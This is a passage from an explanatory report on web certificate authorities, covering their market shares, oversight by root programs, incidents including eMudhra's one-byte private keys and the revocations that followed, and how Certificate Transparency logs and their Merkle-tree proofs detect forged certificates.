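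If an authority has to cancel its certificates, or browsers stop accepting them, only its own customers' sites stop working, whereas forgery can affect any site. The damage from such a disruption therefore grows with the authority's market share. Durumeric and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the compromise of the key behind one intermediate certificate would have forced 26% of websites with encrypted connections to get new certificates immediately.

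The number of authorities depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Usage of SSL certificate authorities broken down by DNS server providers* (2026) covers 48 authorities that major browsers trust. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, which presents a public database of authorities' failures, reports that Microsoft's root store, the largest, contains 346 root certificates. The figures are compatible because one organisation can own several roots and Microsoft accepts some authorities that other root programs do not.

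An authority's market share also depends on how it is measured. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of ssl certificate authorities for websites* (2026) counts the websites that use each authority. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) counts the certificates each authority issued over four weeks, which favours authorities whose short-lived certificates need frequent renewal.

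| Authority | Share of all websites, 9 November 2026 | Share of certificates issued, 22 May to 19 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| GlobalSign | 21.1% | not listed separately |
| Google | not listed separately | 13.5% |
| Sectigo (formerly Comodo) | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Amazon | not listed separately | 9.2% |
| GoDaddy | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| DigiCert | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The GlobalSign figure may include many sites whose certificates Google issued, with a chain that leads back to a GlobalSign root. W3Techs (2026) found that Cloudflare handled the traffic of 98.2% of "GlobalSign" sites that used a known intermediary service of this type, and TechnologyChecker reports that Google supplies certificates for Cloudflare's customers. This inference would explain why GlobalSign is so prominent in one column and absent from the other.

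By either measure, Let's Encrypt has more than half of the market, so a mass cancellation there would affect far more sites than one at any other authority. But the number of sites is a poor measure of how much people need them. *WebPKI Market Analysis* compared the number of certificates each authority issued with the number of successful checks of its certificates in the Firefox browser in June 2025. Let's Encrypt had issued 46.1% of certificates but came third in successful checks, behind Google and DigiCert, whose customers include some very busy websites. Firefox has under 3% of the browser market, so its users may not be typical. Still, market share was also a poor guide to importance in the Netherlands, where DigiNotar's tiny share of the world market included services that the government could not easily do without.

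Having more authorities makes each disruption smaller but creates more opportunities for forgery. Suppose that ten authorities each serve a tenth of all sites, that each has a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise, and that every compromise leads to a mass cancellation of certificates. The chance of at least one compromise is then about 1% a year, and each one disrupts 10% of sites. With 100 equal authorities, the chance rises to 9.5%, but each compromise disrupts only 1% of sites. In both cases, an average of 0.1% of sites are disrupted each year.

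### Why careful authorities earn little for their care

A website that hires a more careful authority gains almost no protection against forgery, because an attacker can target a different authority. As ENISA noted after the DigiNotar breach, this gives websites little reason to pay for greater security. One authority's care benefits the whole web, including its competitors' customers, but the authority cannot charge most of those who benefit.

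Buyers who want to reward careful authorities would struggle to identify them. They can't inspect how an authority protects its keys, and DigiNotar had passed its audits before it was compromised. Price is no longer much of a guide either, because Let's Encrypt, Google and Amazon issue 77.2% of certificates, by TechnologyChecker's count, and none of them charges for a standard one. These companies can still have reasons to protect certificates that don't depend on customers choosing the safest authority. Google, for example, owns some of the websites that attackers most want to impersonate.

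Sites can protect themselves somewhat better against disruption, either by arranging to switch authorities quickly or by choosing an authority so large that browser makers would hesitate to remove it. The second strategy favors large authorities whether or not they are careful, and each site that adopts it makes its authority a little harder to remove.

This argument leaves out the root programs, which can punish an authority even when its customers have no reason to. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), certificates from authorities that Chrome does not trust can trigger warnings and error pages. Few websites would pay for a certificate that shows these to their visitors. Grindal et al. (2024) see the arrangement as private companies cooperating to supply a collective good, and argue that people who call for regulation often overlook that companies can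 do this.

Plenty of evidence shows that root programs use their power. *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)* (Wilson, 2026), Mozilla's review of 141 incident reports from two months, traces most of the problems to faulty disclosures and to rules that authorities had not fully built into their automated systems, rather than to weak cryptography or recklessness. In August 2026, after an email from Chrome's root program, the Japanese authority SECOM (2026) reported that it had created a cross-certificate and two intermediates without the required notice and approval. Large authorities can be removed too. Symantec had 31.2% of the market in 2015, according to TechnologyChecker, but browsers distrusted its certificates in 2018.

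But the pressure is slow and uneven. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* covers 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Of the 16 cases in which root programs distrusted an authority, ten followed a documented pattern of earlier incidents. The median time from an authority's first incident to its removal was 3.2 years. Most incidents involve broken procedures rather than attacks, but authorities with poor records could still sign certificates for any site until they were removed.

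In the same data, root programs found 52% of incidents and the authorities themselves only 9%, which is roughly what we would expect if authorities gained little from looking for their own mistakes. But the 9% may be too low, because the database misses problems that never became public. Oversight has also declined. Mozilla took part in the public discussion of 79% of incidents in 2017 but only 8% in 2025, when Chrome took part in 18%. Microsoft, which has the largest root store, made no recorded comment on any of the 1,690 incidents. An authority trusted only by Microsoft, as Fina was, may therefore face less scrutiny than one that needs Chrome's approval.

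Root programs can thus penalize careless authorities, but only after somebody notices the carelessness. They can also require every authority to meet the same minimum standard, which reduces the overall risk far more than one site's choice of authority does. Even with both measures, any authority that remains trusted can sign a certificate for any name.

### Limits on which names an authority may sign

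Name constraints do change that rule. A certificate that gives an intermediate signing power can list the domains the intermediate may sign for. When a browser checks a chain, it rejects any certificate for a website outside those domains. The check runs in the visitor's browser, so it still works if an attacker controls the intermediate's key. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar's certificates only for names ending in .nl, the false Google certificate would have failed, although Dutch websites would have remained exposed.

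Such limits suit a government or company that needs certificates only for its own domains, but they work much less well for a commercial authority because it wants to sell to anyone. In 2013 Durumeric and colleagues found name constraints on only 7 of the 1,832 signing certificates.

The limits also depend on software that enforces them. In 2017 the authority QuoVadis cross-signed a Swiss government intermediate and listed the domains it could sign for, but did not mark the list as "critical". Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't understand a critical entry, but it may ignore an entry without that mark. Programs that did not support these lists, called name constraints, could therefore have accepted a certificate from the Swiss intermediate for any website. Hiller and colleagues found no sign of misuse, and all 1,039 certificates they observed were for permitted domains.

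Domain owners can use Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) to state which authorities may issue certificates for their domains. They do this by publishing a record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names. Before issuing a certificate for www.example.com, an authority looks for a record under that name, then under example.com, and then under com. If the first record it finds names other authorities, the authority must refuse. The industry's standards body made this check compulsory in 2017 (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024, *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*).

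CAA can prevent honest mistakes, such as an authority being tricked into issuing a certificate to an applicant whom the domain's owner never sent to it, but only if the owner writes the record correctly and the authority reads it correctly. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues collected 4.6 million different certificates over two weeks in June 2024 and checked them against the domains' records. Two domains had misspelled "issue" with an extra s, which in at least one case removed every restriction the owner had meant to impose. The authority GoDaddy had misread some records and confirmed the fault when the researchers reported it. Some records also permit more than their owners may realise. The German bank DKB has its own dedicated authority, run by DigiCert, but the bank has to name "digicert.com" in its record, which permits all of DigiCert's subsidiaries to issue certificates for it.

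A compromised authority can ignore the CAA record, because the authority reads it before signing and the visitor's browser does not check it afterwards. If DigiNotar had run a CAA check at the same stage as its staff approvals, the intruder would have skipped both. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) contrasts these records, which authorities consult before issuing a certificate, with public logs, which let owners see the certificate afterwards.

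Browsers could not easily take over the CAA check. The record shows which authorities may issue certificates now, but a site may have changed authorities since it got its current certificate. A browser that checked the certificate against the record would reject some genuine sites. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues add that ordinary records have no signature or period of validity, so an investigator can't later prove what a record contained when the authority consulted it.

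Another system, DANE, lets a website's owner publish which certificate or key visitors should expect. The visitor's software could then reject a false certificate even if a compromised authority had issued it, as Chrome did with the false Google certificate through pinning. ENISA listed DANE among the possible remedies in 2011, but noted that it depends on DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect the directory's records from forgery.

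## Other failures: deceived staff, careless checks and guessable keys

The intruder at DigiNotar had to work through a divided network to reach the signing servers. But false certificates can also appear without a break-in to an authority's core systems. Outsiders have logged in as an authority's business partners or tricked its staff, employees have picked the wrong setting, and an authority has created keys that anyone could guess. Those keys belonged to the Indian authority eMudhra and came to light in October 2026.

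### Comodo's partner and TürkTrust's wrong setting

Authorities can let partner companies check applicants. When a partner approves a request, the authority's servers sign the certificate. In March 2011 an attacker obtained the login that an Italian reseller used to approve requests at Comodo, then one of the largest authorities. The attacker used it to request certificates in the names of Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla, and Comodo's servers signed them. According to notes in the source code of Cobalt, a small browser made by Google, there were nine certificates in total.

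Comodo noticed within hours, revoked all nine certificates and told the browser makers, who had blocked them by 23 March, about a week after the attack. One, for Yahoo's login page, briefly appeared on a server in Iran, but no victims are known. When DigiNotar was breached a few months later, it did not tell the browser makers.

No attacker was involved in the failure at TürkTrust, a Turkish certificate authority. In August 2011 two customers ordered ordinary website certificates, but TürkTrust sent them intermediate certificates because it had left test settings on its live system. Each customer could then sign certificates for any website, apparently without knowing it. One of them, Ankara's public transport authority, later installed its certificate in a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic by automatically making certificates for the sites people visited, including Google's.

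Chrome detected the problem on 24 December 2012, some 16 months after the mistake, through its pinning of Google's keys, the same check that had exposed DigiNotar. Google blocked the transport authority's intermediate the next day. TürkTrust then found the other customer's intermediate in its records, and Google blocked it on 26 December. The interception seems to have affected only people on the transport authority's network, and there is no evidence that anyone meant to attack them.

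### Fina's test certificates

The Croatian authority Fina said that its twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 were also a mistake. It said that staff had entered the address by accident while testing on its live system, and that the private keys had never left its control. Outsiders cannot check where the keys were. The certificates became widely known on 3 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first one, when somebody posted a report about them to Mozilla's public mailing list.

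The address matters more than most because it belongs to a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software can contact the service over an encrypted connection so that nobody in between can read or change the answers. Unmitigated Risk (2025) points out that an attacker who held a false certificate and could reroute traffic could intercept these lookups, before the user's secure connections had formed. No such attack is known. Still, the usual check that the applicant controls the address would have stopped all twelve certificates, and Fina's staff could evidently bypass it during a test.

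### DigiCert's support desk

In April 2026, DigiCert, one of the large commercial authorities, mis-issued 27 code-signing certificates after an attack that began with a malicious file sent through its customer support chat. NewMaxx (2026) summarises DigiCert's final report to Mozilla in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)*.

A code-signing certificate ties a key to a software publisher's name. It lets a computer show users who made a program, and security software may be less likely to flag a signed program. These 27 were "extended validation" certificates, which require the authority to also verify that the publisher legally exists. The attacker used them to sign a family of malware called Zhong Stealer.

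An outside researcher discovered the problem and told DigiCert, whose own monitoring had missed it. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates in total. Criminals used some of these certificates, whereas the Comodo and Fina incidents are known only to have created a risk of attack. DigiCert's stricter checks on applicants did not protect against someone who got in through the support desk.

### eMudhra's one-byte keys

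Comodo, TürkTrust, Fina and DigiCert each signed something they should not have, but eMudhra's mistake allowed anyone to sign in its name without access to its systems. The company is based in Bengaluru and earns nearly all its money from other products, such as electronic signatures. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) describes it as one of the few Indian root authorities that major browsers trusted.

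In April 2025 eMudhra held a key ceremony, the formal procedure for creating an authority's most important keys, and produced eight intermediate certificates. Six could sign website certificates and two could sign code-signing certificates. Each private key should have been a random number about 116 digits long, but the eight keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

To see why this was fatal, it helps to know how such a key works. The keys rely on an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key P is the point that results from adding up d copies of G:

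P = d × G = G + G + … + G (d copies).

A computer can do this quickly even when d is enormous. It doubles G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds together the ones it needs. For P-384, the curve eMudhra used, this takes fewer than 800 steps. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to get back from P to d. There are about 10^115 possible values of d, and the best known methods for ordinary computers need around 10^57 steps to find the right one.

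This protection depends on the private key d being large and random. A P-384 private key takes up 48 bytes, but in eMudhra's keys the first 47 were zero, so each key was a number from 1 to 255. Anyone with the public certificate could compute G, 2G, 3G and so on until a result matched the certificate's public key. This took at most 255 steps, and only four for the key 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys this way on a laptop in less than a second.

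Anyone with one of the six website keys could sign a certificate for any domain, and it would chain to a root that browsers and operating systems accepted. DigiNotar's intruder had less freedom because they never obtained the company's keys. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) writes that no private key able to issue trusted web certificates had ever been fully compromised before.

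### How the weak keys came into use

eMudhra's explanation changed between October and November. In October eMudhra apologised for a "script error", and according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*, it said that the script had made the weak keys alongside the intended ones. Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026) reports that staff then used the weaker keys at the ceremony by mistake. shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, likewise blames a test script and a naming mix-up. On this account eMudhra had eight good keys and put the wrong ones into its certificates.

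The November account, Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, reports that eMudhra had written its own Python program to move keys between hardware security modules, the kind of device that kept DigiNotar's private keys away from its intruder. A fault in the program cut each of the eight private keys down to a single byte.

The two accounts may describe the same event. A program that wrote shortened copies while leaving the originals in place would have produced weak keys "alongside" good ones, and staff could then have picked up the copies. The values are scattered between 0 and 255, as random bytes would be whether they came from a test or from the remains of longer keys, so they do not help to decide between the accounts. *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам* (Antipov, 2026) reports that eMudhra had still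 not published the faulty code at the start of November.

### Eighteen months of missed chances

In May 2025 Sectigo, formerly Comodo, cross-signed all eight intermediates with one of its old roots. Each weak key then had two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo, so software that trusted either root could accept a forgery.

Sectigo could hardly have spotted the problem with the usual certificate checks. Helme explains that the point 4 × G is as valid as any other point on the curve, so the certificates pass every structural check. A working random number generator would produce a P-384 key below 256 about once in 10^113 attempts, which may be why hardly anyone thought to test for one.

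Formal oversight of eMudhra picked up smaller faults. Root programs require authorities to enter new intermediates in their shared database within a week. In a bug report on Mozilla's public tracker, naveen.ml (2025) admitted that eMudhra was two days late in entering an issuing certificate created on 30 April, apparently one of the eight. For another 17 months, nobody reported that the certificate's key was worthless. Greig adds that the keys also passed two independent audits.

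On 3 June 2025, someone noticed that the signatures on several of eMudhra's certificate revocation lists (CRLs) did not match its certificates. The bug report *eMudhra* (rob, 2025) quotes the question sent to the company that day: "Are these CRLs signed using the wrong private key?" More than 48 hours later eMudhra had not replied, although the rules required a reply within 24. Its eventual report, on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), confirmed that it had signed six lists with an incorrect key.

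The question came close to the real fault. If a certificate contained the public half of a one-byte key while eMudhra's equipment still signed with the intended key, the lists would have failed the same way. This is an inference, though Mozilla's report on the weak keys now links to the one from June 2025. Mozilla closed the earlier case as fixed about two months after it opened. If eMudhra repaired the lists by signing them again, it had to use the weak keys for the new signatures to match the certificates, and doing so would have hidden the only visible sign of trouble.

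Another chance came in November 2025, when Theo Buehler, a contributor to badkeys, Hanno's program for finding insecure public keys, suggested that it should look for elliptic-curve keys with very small private values. Hanno wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16 on the most common curves, so Hanno's laptop now had one of eMudhra's private keys, the number 4. The laptop already held a collection of certificates that Hanno regularly scanned, which included every intermediate in the root programs' database. But Hanno had not yet added the new keys to the scan, and another eleven months went by.

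### Discovery and blocking

Someone who goes by the name Wayne found the keys. According to shenetworks, it took an afternoon of "playing with some new toys". On Saturday 17 October 2026 Wayne reported the keys to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra, and supplied a proof that anyone could check. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, reproduces the proof, which is the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" signed with each of the eight private keys.

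Browser makers acted much faster than they could in 2011. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the intermediates in Firefox less than three hours later. Users did not have to install anything or restart the browser. Most of the other dates below come from Helme and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*. Information about Microsoft's later steps comes from AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), an automated news summary.

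| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Wayne reports the keys; Chrome and Firefox block the eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them; makers of other software receive a confidential warning |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla announces the problem and removes eMudhra's root from the list it supplies to other software |
| 22 October | eMudhra announces that it will leave the website certificate business |
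| 26–27 October | Microsoft withdraws default trust from six eMudhra roots and one cross-signed certificate |
| November | News outlets report that eMudhra has revoked eight more intermediates |

The three days of secrecy involved a trade-off. Once the public knew that the keys were tiny, anyone with basic programming skills could forge certificates, so it made sense to block the intermediates in browsers before disclosing the problem. But the makers of other software that needed fixing had only about a day's warning. A longer delay would have given them more time, while leaving users exposed for longer to anyone who had already found the keys.

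The danger to users of the main browsers was probably always small. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari accept a website certificate only if it comes with evidence that public logs have recorded it, and nobody has found a logged certificate from the six website intermediates. This is much weaker evidence that users of other software were safe, because such software often accepts unlogged certificates. It is no evidence about forged code-signing certificates, which browsers' logging rules do not cover.

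eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates within 14 hours of confirming the problem, and its chairman, V. Srinivasan, said that there had been no compromise or data breach. The statement may be true of eMudhra's own computers, but it does not answer the main question. A forger could have worked out a key from a public certificate at any time since April 2025 without leaving a trace at the company.

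### eMudhra's exit and the further revocations

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. Srinivasan said that the business brought in only 1% of the company's revenue while its rules had grown more costly and complex, and he blamed "social media amplification" for the extra scrutiny. The company promised to help customers move elsewhere and to keep its revocation services running until the last certificate had expired or been replaced. DigiNotar's failure had bankrupted it within weeks, but eMudhra could give up this small part of its business at little cost, even though that part had enabled strangers to impersonate any website.

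Greig reports a mixed response from the Indian authorities. The Ministry of Electronics and IT said it was investigating but accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering". CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, warned that attackers could impersonate websites, steal passwords and make malicious programs appear to come from a trusted publisher.

According to eMudhra, the eight weak intermediates had issued no publicly trusted certificates to customers, so revoking them should have disrupted nobody. The disruption came from the wider loss of trust, because removing a root affects every certificate below it, including the genuine ones customers held from other eMudhra intermediates. Jackson warned that software using Mozilla's list would be unable to reach some servers until their operators obtained certificates with a different chain. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*,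 the main public record of the case, also links to complaints that two Indian government sites would not load, including the portal where small businesses register.

In November the number of revoked intermediates doubled to 16. Krčmář reports that the eight newly revoked ones used RSA, an older type of key, and that eMudhra had found no weakness in the keys. But it had moved them with the same Python program, which had put sensitive parts of the keys into an ordinary computer's memory. The company could not prove they had stayed secret. Some of these intermediates had issued customer certificates, which eMudhra says have since been replaced or moved. The company also plans to stop issuing certificates under its remaining root. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported both the new revocations and Microsoft's withdrawal of trust.

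### Cleaning up other software

Browsers are only a small part of the software that relies on certificates. Programming languages, download tools and the programs that install updates also make encrypted connections, usually without a person watching. According to Helme, most of them by default trust a list of authorities stored on the computer's disk, do not check whether a certificate has been revoked, and do not require a log entry. eMudhra's and Sectigo's revocations had no effect on programs with these defaults, which needed a new list or other update.

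A forged certificate could also do more harm outside the browser. Many tools install themselves by downloading a script over an encrypted connection and running it immediately, with no other check on where it came from. An attacker who intercepted the download and presented a forged certificate could run any program on the victim's machine. Helme mentions another target, the automated systems that companies use to build software, because these fetch outside code and hold the passwords and signing keys needed to publish the finished product.

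Jackson's advice to maintainers of trusted-authority lists depended on what their software could do. Software that reliably checked for revocation and refused to connect when it got no answer was already safe. If the maintainers could block individual intermediates, they should do so at once. Otherwise they should consider removing the roots altogether, as Mozilla did for the programs that use its list without Firefox's separate blocking system. Removing the roots protects users but also cuts off genuine sites. Sectigo's cross-signatures made the choice harder, because a program that trusted Sectigo's old root would remain exposed even after removing eMudhra's.

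*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists separate fixes for more than 20 programs and systems, including several versions of Linux, the Python, Go and Node.js programming tools, and curl, a widely used download program. Some fixes, including the one for the operating system FreeBSD, were still pending when the list appeared. A fix helps only after somebody installs it. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that lists of trusted authorities are embedded in dozens of products and that most organisations have no inventory of where these lists are. He expected the last exposed systems to be old releases, forgotten server software and devices with built-in lists. The original intermediates do not expire until April 2040, so a device that never receives an update could keep accepting them for more than 13 years.

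### What Cloudflare measured in October

Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether anyone was exploiting the keys and how much software still accepted them. Cloudflare's own systems had trusted eMudhra too. The company began repairing the most important ones on 19 October, and Antipov reports that an AI search of its source code took four hours to identify the remaining components that might be vulnerable. By 30 October it had fixed all its priority systems, with a few minor tasks left.

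Visitors to many websites connect to Cloudflare, whose Pingora software may then open another connection to the website's own server. From 21 October, Pingora recorded each attempted connection that involved a certificate based on one of the weak keys. Antipov reports about 22,000 attempts in a week. About two thirds were to test sites set up to see whether software would reject the keys. Nearly all the rest were to servers whose owners had apparently used the weak keys to make their own certificates.

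That left about 160 connections in which the name on the certificate did not match the site Pingora was trying to reach. Some of the names belonged to services for internet-connected devices. Some certificates were valid for over two years, far longer than the industry's rules now allow. One was dated less than an hour after Mozilla's report on the keys became public on 20 October. A forger can write any date into a certificate, so the date does not prove when the certificate was made, but forging it within the hour would have been easy.

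Cloudflare found no sign of interception. The certificates in these 160 connections had the wrong names on them, so they would have failed a normal check, and they looked more like somebody had installed them on the servers directly. But the recording started four days after Wayne's report and almost 18 months after eMudhra made the keys, and it covered only connections that Pingora opened. It could not have detected an attack on a traveller's laptop at an airport or on a company's update system in 2025. Even during that week, a careful attack on a few people would have been much harder to notice than a campaign as large as the one in Iran in 2011.

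To estimate how much software was still vulnerable, Cloudflare added about 50 million probes to the pages it uses to screen visitors for bots. Each probe indirectly tested whether the visitor's software would accept a certificate chain that included a weak key. Up-to-date browsers mostly rejected the chain. Android WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages, accepted it in roughly 30 to 40% of probes. Automated programs accepted it more often, and in traffic from large networks, software accepted it in more than half of probes.

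These percentages do not apply to internet users in general, as Cloudflare warned. Its screening pages attract a disproportionate number of bots, and a single bot on an outdated system may account for many probes. This bias matters less for the question of whether programs other than browsers still accepted the keys. Large numbers of them clearly did, even though Chrome and Firefox had blocked the keys on the day of the report. Cloudflare also found that repairs had slowed markedly after the first few days.

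## Finding forged certificates through public logs

Even before anyone reported eMudhra's guessable keys, the main browsers would have rejected a certificate forged with them unless the operators of public logs had promised to record it. These logs are part of Certificate Transparency, a system that the DigiNotar breach helped prompt, according to Cloudflare. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the design that browsers still use. The design makes a false certificate hard to use without also making it public, though an authority can still sign one.

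### From the authority to the log and back

Suppose a bank orders a certificate. The authority first signs a draft called a precertificate. The draft has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it to run a website. Signing a false draft breaks the rules just as signing a false certificate does.

The authority sends the draft to a log, a public server that should only add entries. The authority also sends the certificates that connect the draft to a root, and the log's software checks this chain. Without the check, anyone could flood the log with junk, and an investigator who found a false certificate might not be able to tell which authority had signed it.

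The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the public record within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The authority can then issue the certificate without waiting for the log to update. It collects timestamps from two or more logs, copies them into the final certificate and signs it. When a customer visits the bank's website, the browser checks the signatures on these timestamps as well as the certificate's own chain. If there are too few valid timestamps, the connection fails.

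Programs called monitors download every new entry from the logs. Anyone can run one, and some companies alert paying customers whenever a certificate for their domain appears. Monitors can't determine whether a certificate is forged, because only the domain's owner knows which certificates it ordered.

Anyone can submit a certificate that leads to an accepted root, so an attacker can get promises for a forgery as easily as the bank can for a genuine certificate. But the attacker then has to publish the forgery where the bank can find it.

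### How a Merkle tree exposes changes

Logs would be little use if their operators could delete an entry without anyone noticing. To prevent this, a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which relies on a hash function. A hash function turns any data into a short string, here 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash.

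Take a log with four certificates, C1 to C4. The software hashes each certificate to get h1 to h4, and then hashes the results in pairs:

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The log signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement, called a tree head, commits the log to all four certificates in that order.

To prove that C3 is in the log, the operator only has to supply h4 and h12, which form an inclusion proof. The person checking hashes C3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. A proof for a log with n certificates therefore contains about log2(n) hashes, which is 2 for four certificates, 10 for a thousand, and 30 (less than a kilobyte)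 for a billion.

A consistency proof shows that a log's earlier entries have not changed. Suppose the operator signed a root when the log held only the first three certificates. That root was H(h12, h3), because C3 had no partner yet. The operator now supplies h12, h3 and h4. The checker combines h12 with h3 and checks that the result matches the old root. The checker then combines h3 with h4, combines h12 with that result, and checks that the final hash matches the new root. Both roots are computed from the same h12 and h3, so the first three certificates are the same in both. If the operator had replaced C1, h12 would have changed and the old root would no longer match. For a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

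A single wrong bit can ruin a log built this way. On 30 June 2021, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer calculated a root from the 65,569,149 entries of the Yeti 2022 log that did not match the root the log had signed. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains how he traced the fault to one entry, then flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn until one change produced a match. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably altered the bit before the log signed the root. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required a certificate that produced the damaged hash.

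### What the logs change

Software that enforces logging now rejects any certificate missing from the public logs, so an attacker has to log a forged certificate to use it against that software. The domain's owner can then see the forgery, usually within a day. If browsers had enforced logging in 2011, Google could have found DigiNotar's false certificate without waiting for a user in Iran to complain. The intruder deleted records from DigiNotar's database but could not have deleted a log's copy from there.

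Logs have helped expose misconduct by a large authority. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) cites the case against Symantec, in which investigators found several unauthorised certificates in the logs.

But a forged certificate that has been logged works until somebody acts on it. An attacker who needs only an hour may have finished before the log entry appears. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the domain's owner may never check the logs, or that the authority may refuse to revoke the certificate.

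Fina's false certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed in the logs, even though Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service. Cloudflare's monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review by hand, so Cloudflare had not turned it on for all of its own domains.

The volume of certificates makes this problem worse. Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Let's Encrypt's older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, and monitors sometimes overloaded them by trying to read everything. When operators limited download rates to prevent this, monitors took longer to find false certificates.

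### Why the logs need watching too

Treitz found no major browser that uses the proofs described above to check whether a certificate is really in a log. Asking the log would slow the connection and tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Keeler (2025) says in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that Firefox simply treats the logs' promises as additional signatures. A browser therefore still has to trust the authority, and now has to trust the logs as well.

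A dishonest log operator could promise to record a certificate and then leave it out. Monitors would not notice because they would never see the certificate. To detect the omission, someone who had received the promise would have to request an inclusion proof from the log.

A log's operator could also keep two versions of its tree, which researchers call a split view. The operator could show the bank's monitor a version without the forgery and show the victim a version that contains it. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. People would detect the deception only if they compared the tree heads they had received, since two signed tree heads with different roots for the same number of entries prove that the log has more than one version.

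Laurie and colleagues expected software to make such comparisons routinely, a practice called gossip, but left the method for a later document. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed using routers and similar equipment to collect tree heads that pass through a network unencrypted. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposed independent "witnesses", which could prevent split views rather than only detect them.

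Treitz tested these ideas with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Under the basic design, investigators can reliably identify who was responsible for a false certificate only if the log is honest. Gossip did not remove that condition, because comparing tree heads cannot reveal an omitted certificate if everyone sees the same incomplete tree. Auditing the promises removed the condition. For users who have opted in, Chrome sends Google the promises for a random sample of certificates, and Google checks whether the logs kept them.

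Browsers also reduce the danger by requiring promises from more than one log. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two promises for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. At least two must come from logs run by different operators, so one dishonest operator normally cannot hide a forgery alone.

### How logs have failed

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's useful life. Six logs never added certificates they had promised to include, and four published conflicting tree heads. A dishonest log would produce the same symptoms, but Ayer mostly blames faulty software and operator mistakes. One operator, for example, had used a real log's key for a test log.

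Ayer attributes only one failure to a security breach. In May 2020, DigiCert discovered that an intruder had gained access to the signing key of one of its logs through a known software flaw. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, thought the intruder had not realised the key was accessible and was using the servers for something else. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome cannot distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour, and that its policy of requiring several logs allows for this.

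When a log fails, browsers usually "retire" it. They stop accepting its new promises, but its earlier ones still count towards the total a certificate needs, as long as another promise comes from a log in good standing. This leaves most websites unaffected, so browsers can drop a log much more easily than an authority.

Failures continued in 2025. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, announced the retirement of another Yeti log after errors its operator could not repair. In September a software bug put wrong data into two entries of a newer log, and van Pelt (2025), in *Retire halloumi2026h2*, recorded that log's retirement. Operators can also cause trouble by closing a log too early. A contributor to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, a discussion from January 2026, warned that if browsers still accept a log after it shuts down, monitors may be unable to see certificates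 that browsers trust.

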